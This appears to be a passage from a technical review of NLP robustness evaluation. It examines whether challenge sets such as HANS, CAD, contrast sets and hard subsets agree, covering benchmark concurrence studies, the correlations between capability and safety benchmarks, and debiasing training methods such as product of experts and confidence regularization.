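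The correlation of 0.95 is due in large part to learning, since all three ordinary test scores rise from chance to between 84% and 92%. No adjustment for in-domain accuracy removes this common rise. The low correlations are more informative, because a common rise should have increased them too. They may still partly reflect instability, as the score on the numerical test could jump sharply from one checkpoint to the next.

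Researchers usually keep the checkpoint with the best in-domain accuracy. Zhou and colleagues compared this with using 80% of a challenge set to choose the checkpoint and the remaining 20% to test it. For HANS, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, a difference as large as many of the training effects that Ross and colleagues measured. The standard deviation between seeds hardly changed (1.57 and 1.51 points), so an unlucky choice of checkpoint does not explain why the seeds differ.

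In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) directly addressed the problem that scores on different tests rise together. They fine-tuned OPT models with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion, using 32, 64 or 128 training examples from either SNLI or MNLI. They worded each example as a question about whether the hypothesis followed from the premise, and the model had to answer "Yes" or "No". They did three independent runs for each combination of model, dataset and training set size.

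The researchers tested every model on seven datasets from outside its training domain. One was either SNLI or MNLI, whichever they had not used to train that model. The others were WNLI (what a pronoun refers to), SciTail (science exam questions), RTE (general entailment), ANLI (items that people wrote to fool earlier models), PAWS (possible paraphrases with scrambled words) and HANS.

They then calculated a partial correlation for each pair of tests in four steps:

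1. Measure in-domain accuracy and accuracy on the other tests at every checkpoint.
2. For each test, fit a smooth curve that predicts its score from in-domain accuracy.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score at each checkpoint, which leaves a residual.
4. Calculate Pearson's correlation between the residuals of the two tests.

Suppose a checkpoint has an in-domain accuracy of 85%, for which the curves predict 57% on HANS and 54% on PAWS. If it scores 60% and 52%, its residuals are +3 and −2 percentage points. If most checkpoints that do better than predicted on HANS do worse than predicted on PAWS, the partial correlation is negative. Using straight lines instead of curves made little difference.

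The results showed no overall pattern. Two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations were not stronger in larger models, and training on MNLI instead of SNLI made no substantial difference on average. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that the relation between two tests depends on the model and the training data as well as on the tests themselves. They recommend testing on several datasets from outside the training domain.

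### Whether the changing signs mean anything

The recommendation does not depend on the partial correlations. After 128 SNLI examples, for instance, OPT-30B averaged 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, so either test alone would have been misleading. The claim that the relation between two tests changes from model to model is less certain, because noise in most of the partial correlations could produce the same pattern.

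Many of the tests were too hard. The table gives average accuracy in percent after training on 128 MNLI examples. Chance is 50% throughout.

| Model | MNLI (in-domain) | SNLI | RTE | SciTail | HANS | WNLI | ANLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 81.6 | 72.7 | 62.5 | 65.8 | 51.7 | 49.9 | 50.5 | 46.3 |
| OPT-30B | 89.0 | 86.8 | 71.2 | 74.7 | 59.3 | 50.7 | 53.0 | 48.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.1 | 67.1 | 63.1 | 55.0 | 52.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 59.1 |
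| OLMo 2 32B | 87.4 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 53.7 | 61.5 | 68.2 | 68.3 | 66.9 |

The study reports 42 average HANS scores across all models, training sets and numbers of examples, of which 27 are below 55% and only six are above 60%. The OPT models did even worse on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, where every average is between 46.3% and 54.1%. A model that cannot do a task has no robustness on it that could rise or fall. These averages come from the checkpoint with the best in-domain accuracy, and other checkpoints may have scored higher, but it is doubtful that much can be learned from the residuals of two such tests.

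Guessing can even produce a positive or negative correlation between two test scores. Suppose a model does no better than guessing on two tests, one with 60% entailment items and the other with 40%. If it answers "Yes" half the time, it scores 50% on both. If it later answers "Yes" 70% of the time, it scores 54% on the first and 46% on the second. The two scores therefore move in opposite directions as the share of "Yes" answers changes. If both tests had mostly entailment items, the scores would move together. Tests with equal numbers of the two labels, such as HANS, avoid this problem.

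The number of checkpoints also overstates the evidence, because neighbouring checkpoints are not independent. If each residual correlated at 0.9 with the next one in both series, 100 checkpoints would carry about as much information as ten independent observations. With ten observations, the correlation between two unrelated series falls between −0.63 and 0.63 in 95% of cases, by Fisher's method. Seven tests form 21 pairs, and with seven models, two training sets and three numbers of examples, the study covers 882 correlations. Many strong correlations, both positive and negative, would appear by chance.

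This problem should be worse for OLMo 2 than for OPT, because OLMo 2's scores changed smoothly during training, while OPT's swung up and down, which makes its checkpoints more independent. Adjusting for in-domain accuracy does not remove every shared trend. Once in-domain accuracy has stopped rising, the fitted curve predicts a constant score, so any slow drift in two tests after that point remains in their residuals.

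The three runs do not solve the problem, because Boglioni and colleagues fitted each curve to all three together. If one run does well on two tests throughout by chance, each of its checkpoints contributes two positive residuals, although together they amount to a single observation. The runs also differed greatly. For OLMo 2 32B trained on 128 MNLI examples, the standard deviation between runs was 12.0 points in-domain and 24.8 on SNLI. With so few examples, some runs apparently fail to learn the task. The BERT experiments are so informative because their in-domain accuracy is nearly equal, but here it varies, so the comparison relies entirely on the adjustment. A better test would calculate the partial correlation separately for each run and check whether the correlation between two tests keeps its sign more often within one model than between models.

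The researchers also removed all neutral items, to avoid differences in how the datasets use that label. This turns SNLI and MNLI into a choice between entailment and contradiction, an easier task on which the best models reach 98%. Removing neutral items may also make HANS harder to learn. In many of its non-entailed items, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", the hypothesis could be true but does not follow from the premise. Models normally learn such cases from neutral examples, so a model trained only on entailments and contradictions gets less training in answering "No" to them.

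The study does not address the pair that correlated at 0.27, because none of its seven tests is a contrast set or a version of CAD. Its most useful pair for studying shared shortcuts is HANS and PAWS, because both require attention to the order of words that the two sentences share. Only some OLMo 2 models scored well enough on both for a correlation to be informative. After 128 SNLI examples, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 61.8% on HANS and 64.6% on PAWS, and the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 66.7% and 69.6%. That leaves six runs, too few to establish whether scores on even these two tests are correlated.

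## Comparisons across many models and benchmarks

Different models, unlike repeated runs of one model, vary widely in general ability, and a simple calculation shows how much this can affect a correlation. Let G be a model's general ability, and let its scores on two tests be G + U and G + V, where U and V are the parts specific to each test. If G, U and V are unrelated and U and V have the same variance, the correlation between the two tests over a set of models is

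r = Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(U)].

Suppose U and V each have a standard deviation of 5 points. In a varied set of models, where general ability (G) has a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between the two tests is 100/125, or 0.80. In a set of similar models, where G has a standard deviation of 2 points, it is 4/29, or 0.14. The effects of a training method that leaves general ability unchanged would not correlate, because subtracting the baseline removes G. The two tests are the same in all three cases. A high correlation across models is therefore useful for choosing a model, since one that does well on the first test will probably do well on the second, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a training method that raises one score will raise the other.

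### HANS, CAD and hard subsets in 19 models

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, examined whether larger and better-pretrained models still fail the older robustness tests. They fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on common datasets including SNLI and MNLI, then tested them on challenge sets from papers published between 2020 and 2022. The table gives the best results on NLI tests among models with in-domain accuracy of at least 85%.

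| Test | Best accuracy (%) | In-domain accuracy minus test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| CAD for SNLI | 82.9 | 9.2 |
| SNLI hard subset | 85.5 | 6.6 |
| MNLI hard subset, matched | 88.4 | 3.0 |
| Breaking NLI (simple inferences about word meaning) | 97.9 | −6.7 |
| ANLI, third round | 49.6 | 42.5 |

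The lexical overlap part of HANS is nearly solved. DeBERTa-v3-base, a successor to BERT with only 184 million parameters, got 98.5% of these items right after training on MNLI. Since half of the items are entailments, it must have got at least 97% of the non-entailed ones right. The 100 BERT runs that McCoy, Min and Linzen compared averaged 28% on non-entailed lexical overlap items. In-domain accuracy rose much less, from about 84% to 89.7%.

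The same model scored at most 70.3% on the subsequence items and 71.2% on the constituent items, the highest scores in the table. A model that scores 70.3% while getting every entailed item right gets only about 41% of the non-entailed items right. Across BERT seeds, accuracy on the different kinds of lexical overlap item had mostly risen or fallen together. Across generations of models, however, solving the lexical overlap items did not bring similar success on the rest of HANS, although McCoy and colleagues designed all three parts to test closely related shortcuts.

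This makes the total HANS score a poor summary, and in this case the published total is also wrong. Gupta and colleagues list 98.9% as the best accuracy on the whole of HANS, but its three parts are equally large, so the total cannot exceed

(98.9 + 71.2 + 70.3) / 3 = 80.1%.

The 98.9% is evidently the lexical overlap score repeated. A reader who saw only the total would conclude that HANS was solved.

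The gaps in the last column are easier to compare for CAD and the hard subsets, which keep all three labels, than for HANS, which has only two.

Better training data may help with several tests at once. Gupta and colleagues also trained T5-11B, the largest T5 model, on WANLI, an NLI dataset created by crowd workers and a language model together. The model's in-domain accuracy was only 78.3%, but its accuracy was not substantially lower on CAD, the SNLI hard subset or any part of HANS. This standard is easier to meet when in-domain accuracy is low, but accuracy close to 78.3% on the subsequence and constituent items would still be an improvement on the models in the table. With only one model and one change of dataset, the comparison cannot show whether gains on the tests generally go together.

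All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the far larger models of 2026 might score very differently. But a newer model does not necessarily do better after light training. OLMo 2, for example, had modest HANS scores in 2025 experiments by Boglioni and colleagues.

### Contrast sets and CAD in the same tasks

Gupta and colleagues used both contrast sets and CAD for two tasks outside NLI. Judging by the best models, the two kinds of test are about equally hard. On film reviews, the best fine-tuned models got 95.7% of the edited items in the contrast set right and 94.5% of CAD. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the best scores were 79.3% on the contrast set and 78.1% on CAD.

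Gupta and colleagues prompted Mistral-7B with eight examples instead of fine-tuning it, and its results were different. It answered about 84% of ordinary BoolQ questions correctly, but scored 69.9% on the CAD for BoolQ and only 52.5% on the contrast set. Two tests can therefore be equally hard for one model but differ greatly in difficulty for another, so results from CAD may not apply to contrast sets.

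The researchers measured contrast consistency with a different model, Flan-T5-11B, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They prompted it with eight examples per task. They used most of the datasets from Gardner and colleagues and added CondaQA, which tests understanding of negation. Consistency was much lower than performance on the original items. It had risen considerably since 2020 on four datasets but remained low on all of them except film reviews. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering did not raise consistency on any dataset.

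Consistency is lower than ordinary performance partly because it requires a model to answer every item in a set correctly. If errors were independent, consistency should also rise faster than accuracy. With four items per set, an increase in accuracy from 80% to 90% would raise consistency from 41% to 66%. On BoolQ and DROP, however, Flan-T5's ordinary performance was better than that of the 2020 models, but its consistency did not improve to match. The gains on these two datasets therefore seem to have come mainly from items like those in the original test sets. This may be because Flan-T5 was trained on the training data of every task except CondaQA.

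### High concurrence in question answering

Concurrence measures how closely two benchmarks agree in ranking models by correlating their scores over a set of modelling approaches. None of the results above shows this, because they are mostly best scores. Concurrence is also closer to the problem of evaluating a training method, because changing the training method changes the modelling approach.

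Liu and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ, a measure of rank agreement, for 32 question-answering benchmarks and 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020. Among six benchmarks with questions written by people, τ ranged from 0.69 to 0.94 and averaged 0.84. If there are no ties, two benchmarks rank a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs of approaches in the same order, so a τ of 0.84 means they agree on 92% of pairs.

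The agreement was high even between benchmarks with different aims. SQuAD questions mostly ask for facts stated in a Wikipedia passage, while HotpotQA requires combining several facts, but their concurrence was 0.92. SQuAD's concurrence with DROP, which tests numerical reasoning, was 0.77. General progress between 2016 and 2020 probably explains much of this, because the 20 approaches include both early neural networks and pretrained models such as BERT. But Liu and colleagues also found high concurrence within each of those two groups, so the difference between the groups is not the whole explanation.

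They then built artificial benchmarks to find out how little two benchmarks need to have in common for their concurrence to be high. One had no natural-language passages or questions, though it required some of the same operations as the human-written benchmarks, such as matching related words between a question and a passage. Its concurrence with those benchmarks was still high, both for pretrained approaches and for others. High concurrence shows that, among the approaches studied, the same improvements raise scores on both benchmarks. It doesn't prove that the benchmarks measure the same skill, since nobody would use this artificial benchmark to measure reading comprehension. The improvements may come from something much more basic than the skill a benchmark is named after.

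The amount of training data also affected the rankings. When SQuAD's training set was reduced from 88,000 to 20,000 examples, its concurrence with the full version was 0.94. With 1,000 examples, concurrence fell to 0.77. Methods trained on little data, such as the 1,000 examples used in the study of self-rationalization, may therefore rank somewhat differently than they would with plentiful data, even on the same test.

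### Low concurrence in compositional generalization

Sun and colleagues used the same measure for tests of compositional generalization and found much less agreement. They compared six modelling approaches on 18 splits of four datasets, where a split is a particular division of a dataset into training and test items. Training on short sequences and testing on long ones is one interpretation of generalizing to new combinations, and training on some sentence patterns and testing on others is another. Some of the 18 splits were random, for comparison.

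The average concurrence of 0.22 means that two splits gave the same order for 61% of pairs of approaches, on average. Only ten of the 153 pairs of splits had a concurrence above 0.7, which is not much more than chance would produce with just six approaches. Two unrelated rankings of six items have a τ above 0.7 in 20 of 720 possible orders, or 2.8% of cases, so about four of the 153 pairs would exceed 0.7 by chance if each value came from a single pair of rankings. Many of the highest values were between a random split and a generalization split, so the generalization splits did not form a separate group.

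The self-concurrence of 0.76 is the right ceiling for these figures. When Sun and colleagues compared a split with itself, only chance variation in training could change the ranking, and it reversed about 12% of pairs. Two different splits have the same chance variation plus any real difference between them, so their agreement should normally be lower.

This ceiling is an average, and it varies between pairs of splits. By Spearman's attenuation formula, two splits with self-concurrences of 0.9 and 0.5 have a ceiling of about √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.67. The formula also assumes that chance variation in the two sets of scores is independent, which is reasonable here because Sun and colleagues trained each approach separately for each split. HANS and CAD scores usually come from the same trained model, so a lucky seed can raise both, and their correlation could then exceed the agreement of either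 test with itself across seeds.

Floor effects also lower many of the concurrence values. SCAN is a dataset of artificial commands, such as "turn left after jump twice", that a model has to translate into a sequence of actions. On its "jump" split, T5 scored 95.0%, while the other five approaches scored between 0.0% and 0.4%. In ten of the 15 pairs of approaches, both failed almost completely, so their order means very little. Such splits should also have lower self-concurrence, so the average of 0.76 already reflects part of the problem. Still, SCAN's low concurrence with other datasets is partly a result of its difficulty.

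How similarly two splits ranked the approaches depended more on where their sentences came from than on what they were meant to test. The average concurrence was 0.54 between splits of human-written datasets, 0.22 between splits of rule-generated datasets, and 0.19 between a human-written split and a rule-generated one. Sun and colleagues also found that splits from the same dataset tended to rank the approaches more similarly than splits with the same interpretation of compositionality. The NLI results had the same pattern, both for training effects on the two SNLI hard subsets and for stress tests made from MNLI. HANS is rule-generated and CAD is written by people, so this evidence suggests that the correlation between them would be low, whatever shortcuts they target.

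The choice of words also affected concurrence, which improved when the researchers controlled more carefully which words a split used. Pretrained models have already seen ordinary English words in many contexts, so combinations that a test treats as new may not be new to them.

### Fifty-six benchmarks of capability and safety

In the largest comparison, Desai and colleagues tested 53 models from 31 families on 17 benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization and on 39 safety benchmarks. The open models alone range from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. The researchers labelled each benchmark with the concept its creators said it measured, such as bias, and computed Spearman correlations between the benchmarks' rankings of the models. Robustness to shortcuts was not among the concepts, but the results show how well tests of one concept agree when the models differ widely.

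Before analysing the data, the researchers removed four benchmarks on which the best and median models scored nearly the same, and another four on which models often answered in the wrong format. They had found the formatting problem by comparing their rankings of three models with those published by HELM, an earlier evaluation project. The two sets of rankings had an average correlation of 0.25 on the four benchmarks with formatting problems and 0.74 on ten others. With only three models, these averages are very rough, but they suggest that a ranking can change with the prompt even when the test items stay the same.

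On the remaining 48 benchmarks, capability tests correlated strongly with each other almost regardless of which concept they were meant to measure. Reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with other reasoning tests, and summarization was the only exception. The models varied enormously in size, so differences in general ability alone could produce this result. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability, but they suggest that future work remove the first principal component (the dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation).

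Safety tests of the same concept often correlated weakly. For bias, refusal of unsafe requests and detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Because a safety concept may have several dimensions, the researchers do not take this as evidence that the benchmarks are badly made. A model could, for instance, treat men and women equally in one situation but not in another. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that scores well on one refusal benchmark will score well on another.

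Some safety tests correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same safety concept. BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, and the average difference in correlation was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

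Refusal and over-refusal had a strong negative correlation. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmless requests, so a more cautious model tends to do better on refusal and worse on over-refusal. A strong negative correlation can therefore come from a single tendency that raises scores on one test and lowers them on the other. A tendency to answer "entailment" has this effect on the two halves of HANS.

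Desai and colleagues checked these patterns with answers to individual items, using item response theory. The simplest version of this theory gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and sets

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

For every pair of benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, they fitted this formula twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used each fit to predict answers held out of the fitting, and scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities predict better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

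| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

The gains are small, but their order supports the correlations. Treating reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities helps no more than treating two tests of one capability as separate. The large gain for refusal and over-refusal is harder to interpret. It shows that one ability in this formula does not fit both tests, but the formula does not allow an ability to help on one test and hurt on another, so a single tendency towards caution could still explain both results.

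### Shared format and reversed rankings

How a benchmark collects and scores answers had a strong effect on the correlations. The reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks that Desai and colleagues studied used multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key exactly, or free answers graded by a language model. They ran a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. These are regression coefficients, and the similarity between 0.275 and the correlation of 0.27 for HANS and CAD is a coincidence.

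When the researchers classified format only by whether a language model did the grading, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. This does not prove that concept has no influence, because refusal benchmarks often use free answers graded by a language model, and a regression on so few benchmarks cannot cleanly separate the effects of format and concept. SGBench provides more direct evidence for the influence of format, since its multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free answers.

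The bias benchmarks gave a similar result. Scores on the gender and race versions of the same benchmark agreed better than scores on gender tests from different benchmarks, so a shared method, in Campbell and Fiske's terms, affected agreement more than a shared trait. If gender bias and racial bias were two consistent properties of a model, gender tests from different benchmarks should agree with each other.

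*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that can reveal such disagreements within a single skill or topic. A user describes what a model should be able to do, and the tool retrieves relevant items from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. A language model then removes items that are clearly off topic. The user can compare model rankings on the retrieved items with those on an established benchmark for the same purpose.

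The established test for knowledge of Hinduism is a multiple-choice task from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. The tool also found relevant items in HellaSwag, where a model has to continue a text. Some models at the top of the BIG-bench ranking were almost at the bottom on the HellaSwag items, so someone choosing a model for this topic could make opposite choices depending on the test.

Both rankings could be right. The BIG-bench task covers the hierarchy of deities but not the origins of religious texts. The two tests also differ in format, which Desai and colleagues found to be important. Small numbers of items could add to the disagreement. Diddee and colleagues mainly evaluated the tool with 20 retrieved items per request. At that size, the standard error of a model's accuracy can be as large as √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, which is enough to reorder models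 of similar quality. Noise alone is less likely to explain a fall from the top to nearly the bottom, but that result would need to be confirmed with more items.

### Whether robustness follows from performance

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness needs less separate measurement than researchers have assumed, because models become robust on a task once they master it. They tested nine models on six datasets, ranging from the sentiment of film reviews to graduate-level problems. Each model answered 100 items per dataset in 24 configurations. These differed in ways that should not affect the right answer, such as the wording, the worked examples in the prompt, the randomness of the model's output and the addition of meaningless characters. The researchers defined robustness as the share of items on which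 a model gave the same answer in all 24 configurations.

Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.96. Some connection is unavoidable, since a model that is always right always gives the same answer. To check whether this alone could explain the result, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated how consistent a model with accuracy p would be if it made its errors independently in each configuration. Its chance of answering an item correctly in all 24 configurations would be p²⁴, which is 29% for an accuracy of 95% and less than 1% for 80%. On film reviews, where accuracy was between 95% and 97%, the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of items. Their errors were concentrated on particular items, and most other items were easy in every configuration.

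The result also appeared on ToRR, an existing collection of ten datasets that test reasoning about tables. Performance and robustness correlated at 0.91 across the datasets, and models with similar scores usually had similar robustness.

But this kind of robustness is very different from what HANS and contrast sets measure. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues test whether a model's answer stays the same when the meaning does, whereas a contrast set mostly tests whether the answer changes when the meaning changes. A shortcut can make a model succeed on one test and fail on the other. For example, a model that answers "entailment" to every HANS item gives the same answer in all 24 configurations, so its robustness would be 100%, with an accuracy of 50%. On a contrast set in which the labels differ, the same model would have a consistency of 0%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues exclude changes of meaning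 and strong adversarial attacks from their conclusions.

The 92.4% also comes from pooling models and datasets. Nearly every model has high performance and robustness on easy datasets and low performance and robustness on difficult ones. Differences between datasets can therefore produce most of the correlation, even if performance poorly predicts which of two models is more robust on the same dataset. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by 1 point in performance on BoolQ, but their robustness was 78% and 56%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a 6-point difference in performance came with a 40-point difference in robustness. Measuring the effect of training also means comparing two models on the same data, so these comparisons are more relevant to it than the overall correlation.

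Performance leaves only 7.6% of the variance in robustness unexplained, but the typical prediction error is still √0.076, or 28%, of the standard deviation of robustness. If that standard deviation were 30 points across the pairs of models and datasets, predictions from performance would typically be off by about 8 points. Many of the training effects on HANS and CAD in the self-rationalization study were smaller than that.

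The finding does not contradict the weak agreement between robustness tests, since it concerns a different property and mostly compares datasets. The task affects whether its central idea extends to changes of meaning. Results on film reviews suggest that it does, because the best models that Gupta and colleagues tested were about as accurate on edited reviews as on ordinary ones. Results on duplicate questions are evidence against it. T5-11B scored 92.1% on QQP, a dataset of question pairs where a model decides whether both ask the same thing, but only 50.8% on a version made by scrambling words, where high word overlap no longer means that two questions are equivalent.

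## Experiments that change the test items or the training data

Correlations do not show why two scores rise together or separately. An experiment can help identify the cause by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. If two tests measure the same property, a change in training that makes a model rely less on a shortcut should raise its score on both. If only one score rises, this suggests that the tests measure at least partly different things. A gain on both is weaker evidence that they measure the same property, because one method can fix two separate weaknesses. Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change the test items to see how much a score depends on the particular sentences.

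### One shortcut, two sets of sentences

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa-large on MNLI. They tested the models' reliance on word overlap with HANS and with ordinary MNLI development pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | MNLI high overlap, entailed | MNLI high overlap, non-entailed |
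|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

RoBERTa-large is misled by the overlap heuristic almost half the time on HANS but hardly ever on the MNLI pairs. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the sentences.

Joshi and colleagues point out that the non-entailed HANS items require grammar that is rare in MNLI. For example, a model has to know how the passive works, or that "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not entail "The artists saw the authors." A model may fail these items because it has not learned such constructions, even if it handles overlap well elsewhere.

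This cannot be the whole explanation, because we would not expect a model that merely lacked the grammar to make all its errors in one direction. RoBERTa-large got 99.9% of the entailed items right, so it apparently relies on overlap when it lacks the grammar to interpret a sentence. The MNLI pairs are also easier in other ways. Up to a fifth of the words in a hypothesis can be new, and a single new word may reveal the answer. The negation shortcut probably also works on some pairs. So the 93.6% may underestimate the model's reliance on overlap, and the 56.2% may overestimate it.

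### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Joshi and colleagues trace the problem to a difference between two kinds of spurious feature, which they define with two probabilities. For a feature x and a label y,

- the probability of necessity is the chance that the label would stop being y if one replaced x, given an example that has both x and y;
- the probability of sufficiency is the chance that the label would become y if one added x, given an example that has neither.

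A director's name in a film review is irrelevant to the label. It scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, because changing "Spielberg" to another name doesn't change the sentiment. The word "not" scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because removing it from a contradiction often changes the label, but adding it to a sentence doesn't reliably produce a contradiction.

Word overlap, like the word "not", is relevant to whether one sentence entails another. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing a shared word in the second sentence usually destroys the entailment, as in "The teacher paid the doctor" or "The actor liked the doctor", unless the new word means much the same, as in "An actor paid the doctor". Overlap is therefore necessary for many entailments, and a good model should take account of it. But it is not sufficient, because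 "The doctor paid the actor" is not entailed even though all its words appear in the first sentence.

This makes overlap harder to test. A researcher can change an irrelevant feature and check that the model's answer stays the same. Changing the overlap usually changes the correct answer too, so a researcher has to keep the overlap fixed and change the label by some other means, such as word order, voice or an adverb. The score then also depends on whether the model handles that other change correctly. For this reason alone, two well-made tests of overlap can give different results for the same model.

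It also makes reliance on overlap harder to remove. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on high-overlap MNLI pairs, with equal numbers of each label, so that overlap could not predict the label. The model did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments. They repeated the experiment with an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, and found no large difference in performance between examples with and without it. High-overlap entailments often depend on synonyms, such as "the whole week" and "the entire week", while low-overlap ones may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the labels removes the correlation but does not teach the model what low-overlap pairs require.

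Joshi and colleagues apply the distinction to overlap and negation, but it also fits the words that crowd workers edit in CAD. When a worker changes "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", the label changes, so the edited words are necessary by construction. They aren't sufficient, because "on the soccer field" contradicts the premise only if the premise places the students somewhere else, in this case a lecture hall. Success on this item depends on distinguishing a lecture hall from a soccer field, while success on a HANS item may depend on interpreting a passive sentence. A model can easily have one ability without the other, so its CAD and HANS scores could diverge even if it had no particular tendency to use shortcuts.

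### Training objectives aimed at one shortcut

Starting in 2019, researchers developed training methods that discourage a model from using a known shortcut. Most begin with a weak "biased model" that is given only the shortcut. Its input is a few measures of how many words the two sentences share if the shortcut is word overlap, or the hypothesis alone if the shortcut is cues in the hypothesis. The main model then learns less from the examples that the biased model can already solve.

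In the method called product of experts, the researchers multiply the two models' probabilities during training. If the biased model already gives the right label a high probability, the main model has little left to learn from that example. The drawback is that it learns less from a large part of the data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed confidence regularization, which keeps every example but makes the model less certain about those the shortcut solves. They first train an ordinary "teacher" model, which gives each label j a probability pⱼ. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of β, the main model learns to reproduce

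pⱼ^(1 − β) / Σₖ pₖ^(1 − β).

The teacher's probabilities barely change when β is near 0 and all approach one third as β nears 1. For example, if the teacher's probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5% and β is 0.8, the new targets are 47%, 26% and 26%.

Two other approaches need no description of the shortcut. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained a simple bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and collected the 63,390 MNLI examples that it never learned, or learned and later got wrong. They fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI, then on these examples alone. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) used multi-task learning in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, training BERT on MNLI together with SNLI and two paraphrase datasets.

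The table gives accuracy in percent before and after each change, all for BERT-base. The hard subset is that of matched MNLI.

| Method and target | Source | In-domain | HANS | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence regularization, overlap | Utama and colleagues | 84.3 → 84.3 | 61.1 → 69.1 | Not tested |
| Product of experts, overlap | Utama and colleagues | 1.6 points lower | 61.1 → 69.2 | Not tested |
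| Confidence regularization, hypothesis cues | Utama and colleagues | 84.3 → 84.6 | Not tested | 76.8 → 78.3 |
| Product of experts, hypothesis cues | Utama and colleagues | 84.3 → 83.5 | Not tested | 76.8 → 79.8 |
| Extra training on examples a bag-of-words model forgets | Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues | 84.4 → 83.1 | 62.9 → 70.5 | No gain |
| Extra training on examples a hypothesis-only model forgets | Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | 76.5 → 78.0 |
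| Multi-task learning, no specific target | Tu and colleagues | 84.5 → 83.7 | 62.5 → 68.2 | Not tested |

Each method raised the score on the test for the shortcut it targeted. Utama and colleagues tested each model only on the shortcut they had trained it against, so the table has many gaps and the results cannot show whether training against one shortcut makes a model more robust to another.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues did test for this. Their first method raised the HANS score by 7.6 points but did not improve scores on the hard subset, the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, or ANLI. They improved the hard subset score only when they selected the extra training examples with a model given only the hypothesis. This is the most direct evidence that HANS and a hard subset measure different things, although they do not report the scores behind the first result.

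DRiFt-HYPO, one of the earlier methods in the same study's comparison, is a possible counterexample. It scored 67.1% on HANS, and its name suggests that its biased model sees only the hypothesis. The name may be misleading, though, because Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues describe the earlier work as using a bag-of-words model for HANS, which could also pick up overlap.

### What the gains consist of

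Part of a method's gain on HANS can come from something other than how it handles overlap. Utama and colleagues also trained a model to reproduce the teacher's unchanged probabilities, without any information about overlap. This raised the HANS score from 61.1% to 64.4%, a gain of 3.3 points, compared with 8.0 for the full method. Longer training can also help. Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

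Some of the gain may also come from a general shift away from "entailment". A model answers "entailment" when its probability for that label exceeds a threshold of about 50%. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that ordinary BERT can separate the valid from the invalid inferences in HANS, but only at a much higher threshold. After the extra training, 50% was the best threshold. The method may therefore have taught BERT little new about grammar and mainly lowered the probability it gives to "entailment" when the premise and hypothesis share words. Such a shift would do little for the hard subset, where cues in the hypothesis mislead a model towards all three labels.

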